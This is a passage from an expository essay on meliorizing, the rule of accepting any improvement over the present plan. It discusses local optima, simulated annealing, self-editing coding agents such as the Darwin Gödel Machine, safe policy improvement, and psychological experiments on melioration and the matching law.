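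Pummer instead rejects the linking principle, using a more extreme case. A person can do nothing, press a button that saves a hundred children, or press another button that saves the same hundred and also saves another child's foot. Either button will drop the person into a pit of red-hot coals. Doing nothing is permissible, but pressing the first button is wrong, because the second requires no greater sacrifice and also saves a child's foot. The linking principle implies that someone who is not going to press the second button ought to let all hundred children die, which Pummer finds absurd. He holds that saving the hundred is conditionally permissible, that is, permissible if the person is not going to do the best thing. Likewise, a bystander who is not going to save both children may save one or neither.

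The problem shows a limit of any rule that compares an option only with the status quo. If the bystander could only do nothing or save one child, saving the child would be admirable. Once she can also save both, saving only one is wrong, although the status quo and the outcome of saving one are unchanged. A meliorizing rule permits saving one in both situations because it never compares saving one child with saving two. She also cannot save the second child as a later improvement, because she will already have lost her arms.

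The rule could deal with this by also requiring the agent to take the best of the improvements it already has in view when they are equally demanding. The agent would not have to search for other options, and the requirement is close to what Rogers and Chappell ask of a satisficer. An agent that had both a program to save 1,000 people and a program to save everyone would then have to install the second. It would also have no excuse for saving no one, since it faces no sacrifice like the bystander's loss of arms.

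The addition should apply only to options the agent can take. If it also banned saving fewer people than some unknown, better program might have saved, an agent that knew only the program that saves 1,000 would refuse to use that program even in the last hour before the impact. Those 1,000 people would then die with everyone else.

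## When a series of improvements reaches the goal

A meliorizer that judges its options correctly and can switch freely never ends up worse off than it started, but it may not reach its goal. That goal might be the best option available, a result above a fixed aspiration level, or any acceptable result before a deadline, and a series of improvements can achieve one of these without achieving the others.

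### Improving forever without arriving

Suppose the agent's *n*th plan is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so its successive plans are worth 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. Each plan is better than the last, but every plan is worth less than 1, so the agent will never reach an aspiration level of 2.

An agent with an aspiration level of 0.9 reaches it with the fourth plan, worth 0.9375. But if each plan takes a day to find and the deadline is in three days, the agent will have only the third plan, worth 0.875. If it could also have chosen an unrelated plan worth 3, it misses a much better option. If the plans in the series are the only ones, there is no best option to miss, as with the immortal's wine that improves every day.

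An agent can reach its target even when each improvement is smaller than the last. Suppose the first plan is again worth 1/2, and the later ones add 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. The total grows without limit, so the agent eventually passes every aspiration level. It passes 2 with its tenth plan but needs more than 33,000 plans to pass 10, so it may still run out of time if it has a deadline.

The agent has a firmer guarantee of reaching its goal if its gains never fall below some minimum. If every improvement adds at least *g*, an agent at *u* needs at most (*T* − *u*)/*g* improvements, rounded up, to reach *T*. With gains of at least 0.1, it gets from 0.5 to 2 in at most 15 improvements. The agent can't create this guarantee by refusing smaller gains. If it insisted on gains of at least 0.01 in the first series, it would stop at 63/64, because the next plan adds less than 0.01. It would avoid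 an endless run of tiny switches but still not reach 2.

### Local optima

An agent can also run out of improvements while a much better option exists. Suppose the owner of a bakery could buy a larger oven, hire a second baker and open a second counter, and each change is a waste of money without the other two. If 1 stands for a change she makes and 0 for one she does not, her eight possible plans have these values:

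| Changes made | Plans | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 000 | 5 |
| One | 100, 010, 001 | 4 |
| Two | 110, 101, 011 | 3 |
| All three | 111 | 10 |

If her suggester proposes one change at a time, a meliorizing owner stays at 000, because 000 is worth 5 and every proposal is worth 4. The plan 000 is a local optimum, meaning that it is better than every plan she can reach from it by one permitted change. If someone suggested 111, she would accept it, because it is worth 10. Her acceptance rule compares only the plans' values, however different the plans are, so she stays at 000 because the suggester proposes only single changes.

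The starting point and the order of proposals matter too. Suppose she already has the oven and the baker, so that her plan is 110, and she takes the first improvement proposed. Adding the counter raises the plan's value from 3 to 10. Dropping the oven or the baker raises it from 3 to 4, but then the only single change that improves the plan takes her back to 000. If the three proposals come in random order, she reaches 111 one time in three. She would always reach it if she looked at all three proposals and chose the best.

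A satisficing owner with an aspiration level of 8 would do no better with the same suggester, because she would reject the same single changes. But she would know that 5 was not enough, which would give her a reason to look for other kinds of plan. The meliorizing rule gives an agent at a local optimum no such reason.

The suggester can widen its search when small changes stop helping. Variable neighbourhood search, one of the methods in *escaping local optima*, tries the plans that differ from the present one in a single feature, then those that differ in two, and so on. As soon as it finds one that is no worse, it switches to that plan and goes back to single changes. Starting from 000, it rejects six plans and reaches 111 with the seventh. The number of plans it may have to examine rises quickly with the number of features. If a plan has 100 features and the only improvement requires changing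 a particular five together, the method may have to examine about 79 million plans.

### When improvement is enough

In some problems, any option that is at least as good as all those near it is also the best overall. This is true if the set of options is convex and their value is concave. A set is convex if every mixture of two available options is also available. Value is concave if a mixture of two options is always worth at least the average of their values, weighted in the same proportions, as when spending on anything brings diminishing returns.

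Suppose the present option is worth 20 and a better one is worth 40. A mixture of 90% of the first and 10% of the second is worth at least 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 40 = 22. A mixture with only a thousandth part of the better option is also worth more than 20, so even a very small step toward the better option is an improvement. An agent that can find no improvement nearby must therefore already have the best option.

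The bakery does not meet this condition because the owner can't hire a third of a baker. She could make the set convex by choosing plans at random. A 10% chance of 111 and a 90% chance of 000 is worth 5.5, which is an improvement on 5. But somebody would have to think of 111 before she could include it in the lottery.

Linear programming does meet the condition. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear programs, moves from one corner of the set of feasible plans to a better neighbouring corner, and a corner with no better neighbour is the best of all (Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 1988, *How Easy Is Local Search?*).

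Even without false summits, the agent may never reach the goal if its suggester proposes ever smaller steps. Suppose the options are all the numbers from 0 to 3, and the value of each option is the number itself. The set is convex and the value function is concave, so there are no false summits, but a suggester that proposes 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on will keep the agent below 1.

A meliorizer that can switch freely will also end up with the best option if there are finitely many options and the suggester eventually proposes every one of them, regardless of which option the agent holds at the time. To reach a fixed aspiration level, the meliorizer needs only one proposal at or above that level.

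This guarantee means that the agent will almost certainly succeed eventually, but it may not succeed before its deadline. A suggester that picks one of the bakery's eight plans at random each time needs eight proposals on average to propose 111, and there is a 7% chance that it still hasn't after 20. With 30 yes/no features and a single best plan, it would need more than a billion proposals on average.

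### How long the climb can take

Computer scientists use the term "local search" for repeatedly moving to a better neighbouring option. Johnson and his co-authors observe that the search must stop if there are finitely many options, since it never returns to an option it has left. If the options have only 100 different values, it stops within 99 moves. But options described by *n* yes/no features can have up to 2ⁿ different values, so the number of moves may grow exponentially with *n*.

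They construct an extreme case in which each setting of the features stands for a binary number. The goal is to make the number as small as possible, but each move can lower it only by one, and the search starts with every feature set to 1. It counts down to zero unless it reaches a setting that satisfies a given logical formula, where it stops. With 100 features and a billion moves a second, the full countdown would take about 40 trillion years.

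Predicting where this search will stop is equivalent to finding out whether any setting satisfies the formula. That problem is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also solve a vast range of others for which nobody knows a fast method. Finding some local optimum in this example is easy, however, because 0 is always a local optimum. The countdown takes so long only because the agent has to move one step at a time.

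Johnson and colleagues defined a class of problems called PLS, for polynomial-time local search, to study how hard it is to find any local optimum by any method. In these problems, one can quickly check whether an option has a better neighbour and find one if it does. They proved that one of the hardest problems in the class is finding an option that no change to a single yes/no feature would improve, as in the bakery but with values computed by an arbitrary logical circuit. A fast method for this problem would give a fast method for all the others, but they did not know whether one existed. Ganian, Hoang and colleagues object that this class concerns finding a local optimum, not using local search to find it. A meliorizer that must make each improvement in turn is limited to local search, which may be slow even where a local optimum is easy to find by other means.

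The worst cases appear to be rare. In the studies Johnson and colleagues reviewed, the best local search methods found local optima in a reasonable time. In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest tour of a set of cities. Johnson and colleagues knew of an instance with an exponentially long series of improvements, but it was contrived, and the search had to keep choosing the worst available improvement.

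Local search can finish quickly with a poor result, so programmers usually run it from many random starting points and keep the best result. For the bakery, a search that takes the first improvement it finds reaches 111 from a quarter of random starts on average. Ten independent starts give it about a 94% chance of reaching 111 at least once. An agent can use this method on paper, but it usually can't restart its life from a random position.

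### Accepting a loss for a later gain

In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, the social theorist Jon Elster describes natural selection as a "locally maximizing machine". Random mutations arrive one at a time, and a mutation spreads if it benefits the organism in which it first occurs. Each one that spreads changes which later mutations will be beneficial. The process stops when every possible mutation would be harmful.

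Elster argues that this machine can neither wait nor use indirect strategies. Waiting means rejecting a favourable mutation so that a more favourable one can be accepted later. Suppose C is better than B, which is better than A, and one mutation can lead from A to B or from A to C, but not from B to C. If the mutation to B happens first, it spreads and C can no longer be reached. An indirect strategy means accepting an unfavourable mutation because it makes a very favourable one possible. If A is worth 5, B 4 and C 10, and the only route from A to C goes through B, natural selection keeps the population at A.

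People can both wait and use indirect strategies. Elster's example of waiting is the patent system, which slows the spread of inventions so that there will be more inventions to spread. His simplest example of an indirect strategy is investment, where one takes a step back to take two forward. Experiments on how people divide their time between activities show that they often don't use this ability, and Elster does not claim that they always do. He claims that a special explanation would be needed if natural selection reached the best of all possible forms, and is needed when people fail to do so.

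A meliorizer can use an indirect strategy if its options are whole plans instead of single steps. Suppose the bakery earns its plan's value each day and the owner can make only one change a day. If she makes the three changes on successive days, she earns 4, then 3, then 10, for a total of 17. If she changes nothing, she earns 5 a day, for a total of 15. The full series is therefore an improvement if she will be in business for at least three days, even though each of the first two changes lowers the plan's value. With only two days left, she would earn 7 instead of 10, so she should make no changes. Likewise, an agent that counts the value of continued search in its status quo, as Schmidhuber's machine does, can wait for a better option.

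Some search programs build such series automatically. Johnson and colleagues describe the Kernighan–Lin method for dividing a network into two equal halves with as few connections between them as possible. The method tries a sequence of swaps, always choosing the best one among the items not yet swapped, even if it makes the division worse. It can stop at any point where the sequence as a whole has improved the division. The acceptance rule is still meliorizing, but it applies to the whole sequence rather than to each swap.

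Simulated annealing instead changes the acceptance rule. The name comes from the slow cooling of metal. The method always accepts an improvement, and it accepts a change that lowers the value by *d* with probability

e^(−*d*/*T*)

where *T* is a number called the temperature. At high temperatures, the method accepts most losses. As the temperature falls towards zero, it accepts fewer and fewer, until it accepts only improvements and ties. *Parable of the Hill Climber* describes the idea as taking worse steps in the short run to find better states in the long run.

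At a temperature of 1, the bakery would accept a loss of 1 with a probability of about 37%. If the suggester proposes single changes at random, the search takes about 29 proposals on average to get from 000 to 111. At 111, it accepts a step down to 3, a loss of 7, less than once in a thousand proposals. At a temperature of 0.25, the search is far less likely to leave 111, but it takes about 4,800 proposals to get there. Searches therefore usually start at a high temperature and lower it slowly. A search that cools too quickly may get stuck at 000, as the meliorizer does.

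If the owner explores plans on paper, the losses don't matter, because a bad plan takes only the time to consider it. She can remember the best plan so far and adopt it at the end if it beats her current one, so annealing is just another suggester for a meliorizing agent. If she has to run the bakery under each plan to learn its value, she suffers the losses, and some may be permanent, such as the loss of a dismissed baker who will not return.

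### Programs that rewrite themselves

Recent experiments have tested these ideas with programs that edit their own code. These programs rely on trials, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires a proof. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. In each of 80 rounds, a version of the agent examined its own failures, proposed a change and edited its own code. The language model stayed the same. The researchers scored each new version on tasks from either SWE-bench Verified, a collection of problems in existing Python projects, or Polyglot, a collection that covers several programming languages.

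The best version solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first. On the full Polyglot collection, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains extended beyond the tasks used for selection. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, without any practice on it.

Zhang and colleagues kept an archive of every version that could still edit code, because they expected a program that relied on test scores to get stuck in local optima. Any version in the archive could become the parent of a new one, although high scorers with few offspring had the best chance. Two ancestors of the winning SWE-bench version, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. A strict meliorizer would have discarded both. However, each version's score came from a limited test, so a small drop may have been bad luck.

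Zhang and colleagues also ran the system in two reduced forms. One kept the archive but always used the first agent as editor. The other always built on the latest version that could still edit code. He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, reanalysed the public records of these runs, which give the following best scores on SWE-bench:

| Form of the system | Parent of the next version | Editor | Best score |
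|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Any version in the archive | The parent itself | 50% |
| Fixed editor | Any version in the archive | The first agent | 39% |
| No archive | The latest working version | The parent itself | 23.3% |

The system without an archive, in the last row, was not a meliorizer, because a new version replaced its parent even if it scored lower. Its result therefore doesn't show that accepting one improvement after another fails to make progress. The comparison suggests that a program needs some way of favouring good versions, but it leaves open whether that requires an archive. A program that keeps only the best version so far would help test this, but the comparison didn't include one.

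The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which Zhang and colleagues classify as hill climbing, is a closer match. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), SICA's score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified. That gain is about as large as the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but the systems were tested on different selections of tasks, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better.

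He also found that a typical edit in the full system fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. The average change in score was +1.1 percentage points, against −0.7 with the fixed editor and +0.1 without the archive. He then simulated the runs with edits that were as likely to do harm as good and had an average effect of zero. Selection alone produced best scores of 51%, 44% and 24% in the median simulation, close to the real results. He took the simulation's settings from the same runs, so the match shows only that selection could explain the rise. Still, a suggester whose proposals don't help on average can apparently lead to large gains, as long as the proposals vary widely and the program keeps the good ones.

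### A good score and a good starting point

When a program edits itself, a version that solves fewer tasks may be a better starting point for further edits. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores that earlier systems used to choose which versions to modify with how well those versions' descendants eventually did. The correlations were weak, between 0.27 and 0.44.

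Their own system judges a version by its clade, meaning the version and all its descendants. It divides the number of tasks the clade's members have passed by the number they have attempted. Suppose version A passes 6 of 10 tasks and its two offspring pass 3 of 10 each, while version B passes 4 of 10 and its two offspring pass 6 of 10 and 8 of 10. A is the better parent by its own score, but its clade has passed 12 of 30 tasks and B's has passed 18 of 30, so the system would usually edit B next. It chooses partly at random so that a version with few results still has a chance.

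This estimate correlated with long-term improvement at 0.78 on one collection of tasks and 0.63 on the other. The system's best version solved 56.7% of a set of SWE-bench tasks, more than the rival systems compared, with less than half the computing time. One rival, SICA, ran into repeated errors after using 45% of its budget, so the comparison with it is less informative.

Wang and colleagues prove that a program that knew the true long-term value of each clade could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final version's performance matters, that tests are repeatable, and that each edit uses one unit of a fixed budget while proofs use none. In an emergency such as the approaching asteroid, the agent cannot repeat the test. The practical system can at first judge a new version only by that version's own score, because it has no descendants yet.

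The Darwin Gödel Machine rests on the assumption that a better coder is also better at improving itself, since editing its own code is a coding task. The size of the improvements gave little support for this, because it did not grow with the parent's score. However, agents that edited themselves produced working offspring in 49% of attempts on SWE-bench, compared with 33% with the fixed editor. So the ability to edit may help mainly by producing more working versions to select from.

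Several systems from 2026 work on the suggester. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that it can also change its procedure for proposing changes. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases its proposals on comparisons between agents from different lineages that have attempted the same task. In seven runs of *Organon* (2026), a system for scientific discovery, nothing the original set-up proposed beat the starting program, and all the progress came after the system had revised itself. That fits the view that a better suggester can free an agent from a local optimum, but the evidence is limited. The system never made more than eight attempts before its first revision, and the original set-up might have found an improvement with more time.

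Scores have risen too. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* cites a 2026 result of 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The system that achieved it used a different language model than the Darwin Gödel Machine did, so the increase can't be attributed to its method alone.

### Telling an improvement from luck

All these programs have to decide from a limited number of tests whether a change is an improvement. Two programs that each solve 20% of tasks, tested on separate random sets of 60, will typically differ by about 7 percentage points through luck alone. Giving both the same tasks removes much of this variation, and He estimates that the remaining noise in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench scores was at most about 3.3 points. Even that much noise is enough to mislead a program that tries many changes. If it tests 20 useless edits, the best will appear to gain about 6 points.

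*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that edits itself overnight and runs each edited copy on the same tasks, with the same random seeds, as the previous night's version. The agent receives the average difference between the two versions and its standard error, a measure of how much chance could have shifted it. Left to itself, such an agent tends to test on only a few tasks and treat chance differences as meaningful, so the system uses short tests, which cover many tasks with the resources that a few long tests would need.

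*Infinity Machine* (2026) is more permissive. It accepts a change if the score falls by no more than 0.03, both on tasks that guided the change and on tasks that did not, and if the cost is at most 1.5 times that of the current version. It holds any change that gains more than 0.3 for a person to review. The tolerance prevents noise from blocking useful changes, but small losses can add up. If the program compares each version only with the one before, ten changes that each lose 0.03 could lower the score from 0.80 to 0.50 without breaking the rule.

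Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to act, has a stricter method called safe policy improvement. The program accepts a new policy only when data show with high confidence that it is better than the old one. The data usually come from the old policy, so the program can judge the new one before trying it.

Suppose a website shows each visitor one of two help pages and counts a success if the page solves the visitor's problem. The old policy shows page A to 80% of visitors and page B to 20%. Page A succeeds half the time and page B 70% of the time, so the old policy's success rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54. A new policy would reverse the proportions. It would show page B four times as often and page A a quarter as often, so the agent counts each past success with page B as 4 and each past success with page A as 0.25. The sum of these counts divided by the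 total number of visitors is 0.66, which is an estimate of the new policy's success rate.

The agent then subtracts a margin for chance. One standard lower bound is

*L* = average − *b* × √(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*))

where *n* is the number of visitors, *b* is the largest weighted success a visitor can contribute, here 4, and δ is the chance of error the agent will tolerate. With δ at 5% and 1,000 visitors, *L* is about 0.51. That is below 0.54, so the agent keeps the old policy. With 2,000 visitors and the same average, *L* is about 0.55, and the agent switches.

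If V stands for a policy's true value, the guarantee for each test is

P(the agent accepts the new policy) ≤ δ whenever V(new) ≤ V(old)

This follows because the agent switches only if *L* exceeds the old policy's value. If the new policy is no better than the old one, a switch means that *L* also exceeds the new policy's true value, which happens with a probability of at most δ.

The guarantee covers one new policy, chosen before the agent looks at the test data. An agent that tries many policies on the same data and picks the one with the highest score will be wrong more often. A 5% chance of error on each of 20 independent tests can add up to a 64% chance of at least one error. The agent can keep the total at 5% by allowing 0.25% per test, but this doubles the data it needs for the same margin.

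If the suggester is poor, most of the accepted policies can be worse than the old one, even when every test meets its guarantee of a 5% error rate. For example, if 990 of 1,000 proposals are worse, the agent may accept about 50 of them on average and at most 10 good ones.

The method is also slow to accept policies that differ greatly from the old one. The help page involves one choice per visitor, but if a task involves ten choices in a row and the new policy makes each four times as likely as the old one did, a single past success can count as 4¹⁰ successes, or more than a million, and the margin grows in proportion. If the old policy never took some action, its data contain no evidence about that action. The owner of the bakery may have detailed records of 000 and none of 111. If she accepts only changes that her records support, she will stay at 000 even when someone suggests all three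 changes together.

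## Melioration in people and animals

People and animals often choose one act at a time, rather than comparing whole plans as the bakery owner does or whole versions of code as a self-editing program does. Each act can change how much reward the next one brings. In 1980 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and William Vaughan proposed that behaviour keeps shifting towards whichever activity currently brings more reward per unit of time or effort. They called this melioration. It is a hypothesis about how people and animals behave, whereas meliorizing is a rule for replacing one's present plan.

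### From melioration to matching

Suppose a pigeon can peck at either of two keys. Food becomes available at irregular intervals, about 40 times an hour on key 1 and 20 times an hour on key 2, and stays available until the pigeon next pecks that key. If the pigeon visits both keys often, it collects nearly all 60 rewards however it divides its time. When it splits its time equally, it gets 80 rewards per hour spent on key 1 and 40 per hour spent on key 2, so a meliorating pigeon shifts towards key 1. It stops shifting when it spends 40 minutes of each hour on key 1 and 20 on key 2, because it then gets 60 rewards per hour spent on either key.

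The pigeon now gives key 1 two-thirds of its time and gets two-thirds of its food there. This is an instance of the matching law, by which the share of behaviour that an activity receives equals the share of rewards that it brings:

*T*₁/(*T*₁ + *T*₂) = *R*₁/(*R*₁ + *R*₂)

Here *T* is the time spent on each activity and *R* is the number of rewards from it. A meliorating agent stops shifting time between two activities when they yield rewards at the same rate, so that *R*₁/*T*₁ = *R*₂/*T*₂, and rearranging this equation gives the law.

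Herrnstein noticed the matching pattern in 1961, well before he and Vaughan offered melioration as an explanation. *Melioration as Rational Choice* (Sims, Neth and colleagues, 2013) reports that the matching law and a later extension of it have accounted for choices in hundreds of experiments on people and animals, though choices are often split more evenly than the law predicts. These results are only indirect evidence for melioration, because other processes might also produce matching. In *Deconstructing law of effect*, Gallistel objects that most attempts to explain matching rely on some version of melioration, but none has specified the details successfully.

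The pigeon loses nothing by matching when food becomes available on a timer at both keys. It loses a lot if key 1 instead gives food for pecks, at 120 rewards per hour spent there, while food becomes available on key 2 about 60 times an hour. Suppose the pigeon can collect nearly all the food from key 2 by giving it a twentieth of its time. It would then get about 0.95 × 120 + 60 = 174 rewards an hour. But key 2 would be yielding 1,200 rewards per hour spent on it, so a meliorating pigeon keeps shifting towards key 2 until both keys yield 120. It then spends half its time on each and gets only 120 rewards an hour, 31% less.

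*Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) reports losses of about this size. In about six experiments of this general kind, rats and pigeons typically missed between a quarter and a third of the available rewards. In a variant by Green and others, pigeons' behaviour fell between melioration and maximizing, and researchers dispute why. Prelec (1982) concluded that the evidence from such experiments strongly favoured matching over maximizing, because the subjects did not seem to respond to how much a little more time on one activity would add to their total reward.

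### Earning less from the option that pays more

The harm from melioration is easiest to see when one option is always worth more than the other. Suppose a man chooses each evening between working late (option A) and going home (option B). Let *x* be the share of his last ten evenings that he spent working. Working late is worth 9 − 6*x* to him and going home is worth 6 − 6*x*. Both values fall as *x* rises because too much work makes him tired at the office and distant from his family.

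| Share of recent evenings given to A | A pays | B pays | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 5.25 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 0.75 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Whatever he has done recently, A pays 3 more than B tonight, so melioration leads him to work every evening. Yet his average pay is

*x*(9 − 6*x*) + (1 − *x*)(6 − 6*x*) = 6 − 3*x*

He earns 3 an evening if he always works late and 6 if he always goes home. Each evening of work earns him 3 extra immediately but raises *x* by 0.1 for the next ten evenings, which lowers his earnings by 0.6 on each of them, or 6 in all.

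Herrnstein and colleagues call such an effect an internality, which is like an externality except that the harm or benefit goes to the same person later instead of to other people. They use a number μ for the weight that a person gives to these later effects, which is 0 for a pure meliorator and 1 for a maximizer. In this example, working late seems to the man to be worth 3 − 6μ more than going home, so he goes home only if μ is above one half.

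A meliorizer that compared whole policies would switch from always-A to always-B, because 6 is more than 3. It would also accept smaller changes, such as going home one evening in ten, which raises the average to 3.3. So always-A is not a local optimum for an agent that compares policies by their average payoff. The man stays there because he compares tonight's work with tonight's rest. A meliorizer or a maximizer that valued its options by tonight's payoff alone would make the same mistake, so the failure comes from what the agent compares rather than from its demand for an improvement.

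The better policy gives worse results at first. If the man has been working every evening, his first evening at home is worth 0, the next 0.6 and the one after that 1.2. The first ten evenings total 27, compared with 30 if he had kept working. The totals are equal after the eleventh evening, and going home is ahead from the twelfth. Someone who tried going home for a week would conclude that it was a bad idea.

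Always working (A) and always going home (B) both satisfy the matching law, because under each policy he gives one option all of his evenings and gets all of his rewards from it. So the law can't be used to identify his mistake either. Melioration leads only to always working, because A is the more tempting choice from any starting point.

Herrnstein and Prelec (1991), in *Melioration*, suggest that people make many everyday choices badly in this way, such as how often to exercise and how much to save. No single evening or purchase matters much, but over time the pattern can leave people worse off by their own preferences. Sometimes the harm strengthens the habit. If overwork spoils home life faster than it spoils work, the office becomes more attractive relative to home as the damage grows.

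### Coins, delays and hints

Herrnstein and colleagues describe an early experiment in which 17 people earned two cents each time they pressed either of two keys. The wait after the quicker key was always two seconds shorter than the wait after the other, but both waits grew longer the more often the subject had pressed the quicker key in the last ten choices. A subject who always pressed the quicker key would earn only 67% as much as one who never did. No subject found the best strategy, and all but one pressed the quicker key more often than the other.

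The 1993 experiments varied this design to find out when people meliorate. Subjects operated a "money machine" on a computer screen, and each choice made a coin drop from the left or the right. In one version every coin was worth a cent, but the coins took different times to fall. Coins on the quicker side took 2 + 4*r* seconds and those on the other side took 4 + 4*r*, where *r* is the share of the last ten choices given to the quicker side. Always choosing the quicker side therefore took six seconds a coin, while always choosing the slower side took four. In another version the value of the coins varied instead, with one side paying 1.2 − 0.6*r* cents and the other 0.9 − 0.6*r*, where *r* is the share given to the side with the more valuable coins.

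A separate experiment repeated the version with delays, and some subjects received hints. The medium hint was that repeated choices might change the speed of one or both sides. The strong hint identified the side that would speed up both if chosen repeatedly.

| Version | Subjects | Share of choices given to the immediately better side |
|---|---|---|
| Coin values vary | 20 | about 30% |
| Delays vary | 24 | almost 80% |
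| Delays vary, no hint | 12 | 86% |
| Delays vary, medium hint | 12 | 73% |
| Delays vary, strong hint | 12 | 40% |

A pure meliorator would score 100% in every row. The payoffs had the same structure whether they were coin values or delays, yet the scores differed, so how much people meliorate depends on the task. Herrnstein and colleagues suggest that the effect of past choices is easier to notice when the screen displays the coin's value as a number than when people have to judge a delay. When the delays depended on the last three choices instead of the last ten, the share of choices given to the quicker side fell from about 85% to 46%.

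Impatience could also explain why people chose the quicker coin. To test this, the researchers had the same subjects play a version in which each falling coin cost them a cent, so they wanted coins to fall slowly. Always choosing the quicker side now produced the slowest overall rate, so impatience would have helped them. They did slightly better in this version, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When the last ten choices counted, most people still favoured whichever side looked better at the moment, so impatience can explain only a small part of the result.

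After the experiment with hints, the people who had meliorated the most said they had tried to pick the shorter delay each time, not realizing that this was the worst possible strategy. Several people who had received a hint could describe a reasonable strategy afterwards but had still chosen badly more than a quarter of the time near the end. Some said that they had not believed the hint, or that what they saw on the screen seemed to contradict it. Herrnstein and his co-authors disagreed about whether these findings pointed to a failure of understanding or of motivation.

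*A re-examination of melioration and rational choice* (Tunney and Shanks, 2002) reports four experiments in which people maximized when the size of the payoff varied but meliorated when its probability varied. When probability varied, they did better if the payoffs were losses or if they could first practise without reward.

### Telling people what they could earn

Neth, Sims and Gray (2005), in *Melioration Despite More Information*, tried to help people in the probabilistic version by showing them, after every ten or every hundred choices, how their recent winnings compared with what the optimal strategy would have won. The messages did not help, and 19 of the 22 subjects favoured the option with the better immediate odds. The researchers later noticed a flaw in the version with messages every ten choices. As with the man's first ten evenings at home, that period is too short for changing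 to the better policy to increase winnings.

Neth, Sims and Gray (2006), in *Melioration Dominates Maximization*, therefore gave people forecasts. Thirty students made 800 choices each, and every success paid two cents. The chances of success were the payoffs of the 9 − 6*x* example divided by nine, with *x* again based on the last ten choices. On average, always choosing B would earn $10.67 and always choosing A would earn $5.33. Every ten choices, two groups read how much they could expect to win if they continued as before and if they adopted the optimal strategy. One group's forecast covered the next 20 choices, and the other's covered all the remaining choices.

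| Group of ten | Choices of B | People who favoured B | People who favoured A | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 37.8% | 1 | 8 | $7.27 |
| Next 20 choices | 46.3% | 2 | 7 | $7.81 |
| All remaining choices | 55.2% | 3 | 5 | $8.18 |

The averages rise as hoped, but the differences are not statistically significant. With only ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. The forecasts also showed people how much the best strategy would earn, but not what that strategy was. The few who discovered it rarely went back to what they had done before.

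Even without a forecast, people chose B more than a third of the time, whereas a pure meliorator would never choose it. So "favoured A" means that someone chose A more often than chance would explain, but not necessarily every time.

Neth and colleagues suspect that memory is part of the problem. Choosing A gains 3 at once but loses 0.6 on each later choice, so it takes five more choices to cancel the gain. To learn that A is the worse option, someone has to connect it with rewards at least that far ahead. In a simulation, a simple learning program could learn to maximize only if it used sequences of six or more choices. The students seemed to look back over far fewer. Whether they switched options depended mainly on whether their last one or two choices had turned out well.

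### Whether melioration is a mistake

Sims and colleagues argue that these experiments do not show that people are irrational. The experimenter knows that rewards depend on the last ten choices, but the subjects have to discover how far back the effects reach and whether the order of their choices matters. Ten choices between two options can form 1,024 sequences, and only the number of times B appears matters.

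To see what a person could reasonably conclude, the researchers built a simulated learner that starts with many hypotheses about how rewards depend on past choices. After each reward, it updates the probability of each hypothesis using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs based on evidence. Its initial hypotheses include delayed effects, but for roughly the first 200 choices the best-supported hypothesis is that past choices do not matter.

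Twelve students then played the game for 800 choices each. Seven favoured A and three favoured B. The researchers ran the learner on each student's choices and rewards and checked its estimates after 400 choices. For about half the students, the learner estimated that always choosing A would earn the most in the long run. Students who had seen more evidence for B by that point tended to choose B more often afterwards.

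That comparison could be circular, since people who rarely choose B gather little evidence about it. Sims and colleagues therefore let the learner make its own choices, and it also came to favour A. When they had it choose at random, it needed more than 20,000 choices to learn that B was better, which would take a person almost 24 hours. In the 9 − 6*x* example, someone who mixes the options evenly gets 6 from A and 3 from B. Choosing B more often makes A look even better, because the occasional choice of A then yields nearly 9.

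This account explains several of the earlier results. It correctly predicts that people do better when the effects of a choice fade quickly. It also predicts that they do better when payoffs vary in size, because a single payoff then reveals the current rate, whereas a single success or failure gives little information about a probability. The account offers another explanation for a finding that impulsive people meliorate more. They may switch between options more erratically and so learn less about the long-run effects, even if they care about the future as much as anyone else.

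The claim that melioration is the best response is harder to defend. It depends on the hypotheses the learner starts with, and Sims and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to expect straight-line relationships, which would have helped them here. The students also knew from the instructions that they could win up to about $11, information the learner did not use. They won $7.72 on average, so most of them had reason to suspect that a better strategy existed.

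A person with that suspicion could have tested it by choosing A 40 times in a row and then B 40 times. The odds would have settled after the first ten choices of each run, and the remaining 30 would have yielded roughly 10 successes with A and 20 with B. This test would have taken a tenth of the session and would usually have revealed the better policy. Sims and colleagues found that their learner did much better when it tended to repeat its last choice, and could learn the true pattern in about the time the students had. They say that nothing in the game suggests trying long runs, and they do not claim that the students explored as well as they could have. Their results show that someone can meliorate while trying to maximize, but not that melioration was the best the students could do.

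The hints are a more direct test of whether ignorance is the cause. If ignorance were the whole cause, people who knew about the delayed effects should stop meliorating. With the strong hint, only three of the 12 subjects in the 1993 experiment came close to the best strategy, and two still meliorated. But the hint gave only the direction of the effect, not its size, so the subjects still could not tell whether the later gain was worth the longer wait. Sims and colleagues found that their learner needed several thousand choices even when it knew that rewards depended on the number of recent B choices, but not how many choices counted.

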